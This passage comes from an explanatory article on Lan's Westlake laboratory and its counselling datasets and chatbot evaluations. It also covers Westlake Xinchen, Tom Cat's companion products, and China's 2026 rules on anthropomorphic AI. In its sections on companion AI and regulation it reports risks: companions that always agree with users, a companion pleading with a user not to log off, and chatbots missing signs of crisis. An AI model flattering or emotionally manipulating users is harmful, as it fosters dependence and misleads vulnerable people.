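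To test the data, Qiu and Lan trained copies of one language model on different versions of the sessions and had them continue 101 dialogues from counselling textbooks. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. The model trained on the real sessions scored 3.38 overall. Models trained on sessions with AI-written clients but without the fourth step scored between 3.20 and 3.22. The model trained with the fourth step scored 3.55, above the 3.42 that GPT-4o gave the textbook counsellors, and its reply beat the textbook's in 59.4 percent of direct comparisons.

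So the whole gain came from revising what the human counsellors had written. Part of it may be due to length, because Qiu and Lan acknowledge that AI judges rate longer replies higher, and the revision made the counsellors' turns more than a quarter longer. Short replies have a purpose in counselling. In the sessions that Li and colleagues labelled, about 12 percent of the counsellors' messages were minimal encouragements, two or three characters long, that keep the client talking. But GPT-4o's choices in the direct comparisons agreed substantially with those of licensed counsellors, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

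The revision also matters to researchers who reuse the data. The earlier versions of PsyDial keep the real counsellors' responses, but the final version changes the counsellors' words too. *AROMA* (2026), a study of the roles that AI plays in emotional support, incorrectly describes the final version as keeping the real responses.

### Simulated clients and difficult ones

Researchers now study whether such dialogues resemble real ones. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine collections of partly or fully artificial dialogues with 1,300 English chats between people in distress and trained peer supporters. Two of the nine, PsyDial and SimPsyDial, came from Lan's laboratory. SimPsyDial is a set of 1,000 conversations from 2024 in which one AI played the counsellor and another the client. The team used an AI model to label the emotion in every message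 and tracked how distress rose and fell.

In the real chats, 67 percent of the help-seekers ended in a positive mood. In SimPsyDial, 84 percent did, and they recovered sooner. Suggestions made up 49 percent of its counsellor's turns, compared with 14.5 percent for the human supporters. In PsyDial, which is based on real sessions, 57 percent of clients ended in a positive mood, and suggestions made up under 9 percent of the counsellor's turns.

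Gong and colleagues also measured how much a counsellor's message helps to predict the client's next emotional state, once the client's present state and the stage of the conversation are known. The message helped noticeably in the real chats, but most of this effect disappeared in SimPsyDial, which suggests that the two AIs were following a shared script more than responding to each other. More detailed instructions to the AI improved the timing of recovery in newly generated dialogues but made the exchanges little more responsive. The comparison is weaker for the Chinese data, because the team translated it by machine and compared it with English peer support, not with Chinese professional counselling.

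If the clients in training data recover on schedule, a chatbot may be unprepared for those who do not. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients, who gave one-word answers, rejected advice or hid the real problem. The counsellors found that the chatbots often missed indirect signs of danger and gave advice too early. The team then built an AI client that behaved in similar ways and tested 17 systems on 50 cases, with another AI as judge. These are some of the scores, from 1 to 5:

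| System | Empathy | Engagement | Mood improvement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeChat | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 2.90 |
| PsyChat | 1.62 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 2.98 |
| SimPsyBot | 1.88 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.06 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.12 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 4.06 |

The first three systems are from Lan's laboratory. SimPsyBot scored about 3.2 for mood improvement with cooperative clients and the minimum with difficult ones. GPT-5.4, the best system overall, lost about the same proportion of its score, so the problem is not limited to small models or the laboratory's data. Training on real transcripts does not solve the problem by itself either. PsyChat, which the laboratory trained on Xinling sessions, did hardly better than MeChat, which was trained on SMILE.

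Better simulations may help. Yang and colleagues used client profiles from SimPsyDial to generate 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 difficult conversations with GPT-5.4, then trained a small model on both. Its empathy score with difficult clients rose from 2.10 to 2.80, but mood improvement rose only from 1.10 to 1.42.

### Does AI counselling help people?

All these scores are based on text, and SMILE, the safety benchmark and PsyDial did not measure whether anyone felt better. The laboratory has ratings from actual clients for 479 of the Xinling sessions, but these are ratings of human counsellors.

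Part of the argument for a chatbot is that human help can be hard to get. Tang Luhan, a psychotherapist at a hospital in Zhejiang, told Xinhua that Xiaotian could not replace counsellors but could offer company late at night, when crisis lines are often busy. According to Caixin's summary, China has about 8.6 mental health professionals per 100,000 people, compared with 224 in Germany.

Practitioners have also reported harm. Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI* describes how clients of Chen Kehan, a therapist with 20 years' experience, increasingly ask AI tools to interpret their sessions and sometimes come away with conflicting messages. Other professionals in the article warn that the technology could be making people worse. These reports don't establish how often such problems occur.

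Controlled trials are better evidence, and some now exist for other Chinese systems. According to Caixin's summary, a digital therapy for depression from the company Wonder Lab, which psychiatrists prescribe alongside other treatment, was effective for 64 percent of patients over eight weeks, but the summary gives no figure for a comparison group.

*Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 202 people from the general population. The chatbot was GPT-4o with carefully written instructions and no data from real cases, so it did not depend on collections like the laboratory's. After two weeks, its users had improved more than the control group in depression, anxiety and loneliness. The trial was too short to show whether the benefit lasts, and its participants were not psychiatric patients.

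Huang and colleagues also compared a human-like version of the counsellor with a plainer one. The plainer version was better at relieving stress and the human-like one at relieving loneliness. Removing the hugs from SMILE may therefore have made its chatbot more honest but less helpful to its lonelier users.

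## Westlake Xinchen and the case for emotionally intelligent AI

Lan founded Westlake Xinchen in July 2021, ten months after the first campus tests of Xiaotian. Westlake University incubated the company, according to its Dealroom profile, *West Lake Xinchen (Hangzhou) Technology*. One of its apps, Liaohui Xiaotian (聊会小天), is named after the laboratory's chatbot and offers counselling and companionship. Other products, such as Dream Diary (造梦日记), which generates images and video, and Friday, which writes text, have little to do with psychology. Xinchen also charges other businesses to use its models.

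Dealroom's profile of the company lists more than two million consumer users and over 100 business clients, including Starbucks and Alipay. The profile is AI-written and undated, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### The company and Tom Cat

Baidu Ventures led an early funding round for Xinchen. The other main backer is Tom Cat (汤姆猫), a listed company in Hangzhou that owns Talking Tom, the mobile-game cat that repeats what players say. Tom Cat told investors in 格隆匯's *後續與西湖心辰將加速推進在多模態模型、垂直領域模型及終端軟硬件等領域的深度合作* that it had invested in April 2023 and again that July. By March 2024 it called itself Xinchen's largest external shareholder. Dealroom puts Xinchen's funding at more than 100 million yuan, or roughly $14 million.

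The company Tom Cat wanted a cat character that could hold a conversation. It connected its character to ChatGPT in December 2022 and later tried several open models, but it did not build its own large model. Gelonghui's *The layout and development of the big AI general knowledge model* reports that by March 2024 Tom Cat's Chinese applications ran mainly on Xinchen's Westlake Large Model (西湖大模型).

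Xinchen had released that model on 9 July 2023. At the launch, the company showed a Talking Tom application that could identify objects in photographs, teach spoken English and edit pictures on request. It said that in internal tests the model came close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in writing, conversation and other core tasks. It also claimed sixth and seventh place for cognition and reasoning on SuperCLUE and C-Eval, two Chinese rankings of general models. 中國財富通 published these claims in an article consisting largely of statements by the two companies. The comparisons date from mid-2023, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Even if the rankings are accurate, they measure reasoning rather than emotional skill, which was Xinchen's selling point.

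The partners then built a smaller model for Talking Tom. They trained it on the cat's character and voice and on conversations suited to keeping children company, and it was in use by October 2024, according to Gelonghui's *The 'Zhejiang Jinke Tom Culture Industry Emotional Companionship Vertical Model'*. Tom Cat began selling a talking robot that December.

Xinchen's part in the robot is hard to trace after that. In March 2025, 汤姆猫's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025) described the companion model as Tom Cat's own development and did not mention Xinchen. It said the robot also used three models from other firms: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek and iFlytek's Spark. A program routes each message to one of these models or to the companion model, so an arithmetic question might go to DeepSeek and a complaint about school to the companion model. Tom Cat calls this a "mixture of experts", a term researchers normally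 use for specialised parts inside a single network.

The robot has not changed Tom Cat's business much. AI hardware brought in limited revenue in 2024, according to 汤姆猫's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), but the robot launched only that December. In the first half of 2026, advertising still supplied 70 percent of the company's revenue of 447 million yuan, according to 汤姆猫's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). The accounts have no separate line for AI hardware. Merchandise, the category most likely to include it, brought in 8.3 million yuan, less than 2 percent of the total.

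These figures measure the success of Tom Cat, not of Xinchen, which has other clients. Lan still directs the Westlake laboratory, but it is unclear how involved he now is in running Xinchen.

### What "emotional intelligence" means in a model

Xinchen and Tom Cat both advertised the Westlake Large Model as having high emotional intelligence as well as a high IQ. When Tom Cat explained this at the 2023 launch, it named four abilities. The examples in the table are invented.

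| Ability | What the program does | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stores details from earlier conversations and retrieves the relevant ones | Asks on Thursday how Monday's job interview went | Asks after a partner who has since left |
| Personality | Keeps to one character | The cat stays playful from one day to the next | The cat stays playful when a child is upset |
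| Mood sensing | Estimates the user's state from words or voice | Doubts an "I'm fine" that follows several one-word answers | Takes sarcasm for good cheer |
| Warm expression | Chooses kind and personal wording | Acknowledges a disappointment before offering advice | Comforts someone who needs practical help |

A product can have any of these without the others. For example, a program can sound warm by starting every reply with "I'm so sorry to hear that" without detecting the user's mood, and a shop's database can store customers' details without having a personality. The features are also built differently. A language model ordinarily retains nothing between conversations, so its memory is usually a separate store of notes, and the program copies the relevant ones into the model's input. Personality and warmth come from instructions or training examples, and mood sensing comes from examples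 in which the emotion is known.

Each ability therefore needs its own test. Researchers could give the model facts in one conversation and ask about them a week later, or compare its estimates of mood with human listeners' judgments. Neither 中國財富通 nor Gelonghui reports results from such tests for the Westlake Large Model.

None of the four abilities requires the model to feel anything. A program can label a message as sad if it has learned which patterns of words or sounds go with sadness. A high score on all four would not show whether an AI system could have emotions of its own.

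### Keeping the tone of voice

Xinchen's next model, Xinchen Lingo, was meant to detect mood in speech as well as in text. In August 2024 the company opened registration for tests and planned a launch for 5 September. TMTPost's *China's First End-to-End General Speech Model, Xincheng Lingo, Opens Beta Testing Registration* (2024) reports that users could interrupt the model, control it with spoken commands and have it sing.

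Earlier voice assistants were mostly chains of three programs. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote an answer to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser read the answer aloud. If somebody said "I'm fine" after a long pause and in an unsteady voice, the transcript contained only the words, so the language model received the same input as it would from a cheerful speaker. The synthesiser also received only the words of the answer, without the reason to say them gently.

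An end-to-end model turns speech into a sequence of lists of numbers, each describing a short stretch of audio, and works on those directly instead of on a transcript. The numbers still capture pauses, pitch and trembling, so these can affect both the wording and delivery of its reply. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni is a well-documented example. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), one component processes incoming audio block by block and passes the result to a language model, and the system produces text and speech at the same time. Because it works in blocks, it can start processing a sentence before the speaker has finished.

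But a model that receives the tone of voice may still misread it. It has to learn from examples that a tremor can mean distress, old age or a cold. Designers can also improve the older chain by attaching a label such as "hesitant" to the transcript, though one word carries much less information than the recording.

TMTPost gives no measurements of how well Lingo recognises emotion. One of the few outside opinions of Xinchen's speech technology comes from an investor who tried its Westlake-Omni model at a medical facility. In a question to Tom Cat, which Yicai Global published in February 2025, the investor complained that the model's answers were slower and much worse than ChatGPT's in 2022. A single anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but there is little published testing to compare it with.

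Xinchen also soon had much larger competitors. In January 2025 ByteDance released a speech model of the same kind to users of its Doubao app. Doubao (2025) announced it with the words "High EQ and IQ", nearly the phrase Xinchen had used for the Westlake Large Model. It also claimed that the new model expressed emotion better than the older chain could.

### The argument for companion AI

Lan's quoted remarks, such as those in Innovators Under 35, are about counselling. He does not appear to have argued publicly that AGI needs emotional intelligence. The goal of an AI that keeps a billion people company is a Westlake Xinchen slogan, and the number is a hundred times his own 2021 target for counselling. Lan has no known statements on AI safety or regulation.

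The wider case for products like Xinchen's rests on four premises:

1. Many people need more emotional support than other people give them.
2. A model with the four abilities can provide some of that support.
3. People are better off for receiving it from a machine.
4. Emotional skill is part of general intelligence, so AGI will need it.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Caixin notes that an hour of therapy in China can cost hundreds of yuan or more. The Tencent Research Institute, part of a company that sells AI products, surveyed 2,903 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 40 about thoughts that are hard to tell another person. According to Huanqiu's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (2026), 56.0 percent chose to confide them to an AI and 14.4 percent to a person. The survey shows demand, but not necessarily a shortage of people willing to listen. Some respondents may have friends they could talk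 to and still prefer a listener who will not gossip or judge.

黃, a social worker writing for Academia Sinica's counselling service in Taiwan, disputes the second premise. She argues that AI bases its replies on text and cannot truly understand emotion, and that people express much of what they feel without words. She adds that AI cannot recognise a real emergency and may respond badly to suicidal thoughts.

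These are separate objections. A reply can comfort someone even if the system that wrote it understands nothing, and speech models now receive some of the information that text leaves out. The danger in emergencies is more serious because it concerns what the system does. The counsellors who played difficult clients for Yang and colleagues also saw this danger. So the premise is plausible for everyday loneliness but much less so for a crisis.

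The third premise is the most disputed. FTChinese's *Why AI companions might be communication failures* criticises companions that always agree with the user. The columnist argues that such a product can succeed technically and commercially and still weaken intimacy between people. Friends sometimes tell you that you were wrong, and someone used to a companion that never does may come to find them tiring.

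The way a company makes money can make this worse. Xinchen charges for the use of its models, so it can earn more from longer conversations and earns less from a user who makes friends and stops needing the app. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at the consultancy CCID, told Huanqiu that since 2025 users of social AI products have returned to them at very high rates. That could reflect real help or dependence, and usage figures alone are not enough to tell which.

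The trial by Huang and colleagues is better evidence of benefit, but it lasted two weeks, and dependence may take longer to develop. A useful trial would run for a year or more and measure how much time people spend with friends and family as well as how they feel.

Memory adds a privacy risk, because a companion that remembers well holds a record of its user's worst days. 赛迪研究院's *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025), a policy study, names privacy as one of the main problems facing companion products. In March 2025 Tom Cat said it had a preliminary plan to run a model on the robot itself, so conversations would not have to leave the home. A model that fits in a toy is usually weaker than one in a data centre, so the owner would give up some quality for privacy.

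The premise about AGI depends partly on what counts as intellectual work. If teaching, nursing and negotiation count, a system that could not tell when a pupil was confused would fall short. General intelligence would then include sensing moods. Warmth and a fixed personality are harder to include, because a reserved teacher can still be excellent.

Even if the premise is true, it may not favour a company that specialises in emotional skill. GPT-5.4, a general model, showed more empathy with difficult clients than three counselling systems from Lan's own laboratory. Those systems were older and much smaller, so the test does not prove that specialised training is useless, but it does suggest that emotional skill improves as general models do. If so, the largest developers will acquire it without making it their main aim. Another possibility is to combine models, as Tom Cat's robot does by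 using one for warmth and another for arithmetic. This works when a message needs only one of them, but a pupil in tears over a maths problem needs both.

### China's rules of 2026

Since 15 July 2026, China has regulated such products under the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other central government departments issued the measures on 10 April.

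シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates Article 2 of the Measures in full. The article limits the Measures to services that are open to the public in China, imitate a human being's personality, thinking and style of communication, and provide continuing emotional interaction. A companion app such as Liaohui Xiaotian and a talking robot that remembers its owner both appear to meet all three conditions. A writing tool such as Friday probably does not, because it offers no continuing emotional interaction.

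Providers must meet content requirements, carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 10 regulates how providers design their services, and Article 16 regulates how they protect data, which matters most for products with a long memory. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes that providers are liable if they break the rules.

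The Measures treat the selling points of companion AI as sources of risk. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, identifies the central concern as "anthropomorphic inducement", the use of human-like qualities to influence people. A companion that pleads with its user not to log off would be an example. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Huanqiu that the dangers include emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, manipulation and harm to mental health. The Measures still encourage the industry to develop, and adjust supervision to the type of service and the level of risk.

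Tom Cat must meet the stricter duties towards minors because children are among the main users of its talking products. The company warned investors in its 2026 half-year report that mistakes over data protection or content could lead to penalties or force it to withdraw products.

Xinchen's duties are less certain when it supplies a model and another company sells the product. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for leaving the position of regulated companies unclear, and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. It also objects to the Measures' use of a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and proposes that regulators also consider a user's mental state. This would matter for a counselling app, where a severely depressed 35-year-old may need more protection than a healthy pensioner.
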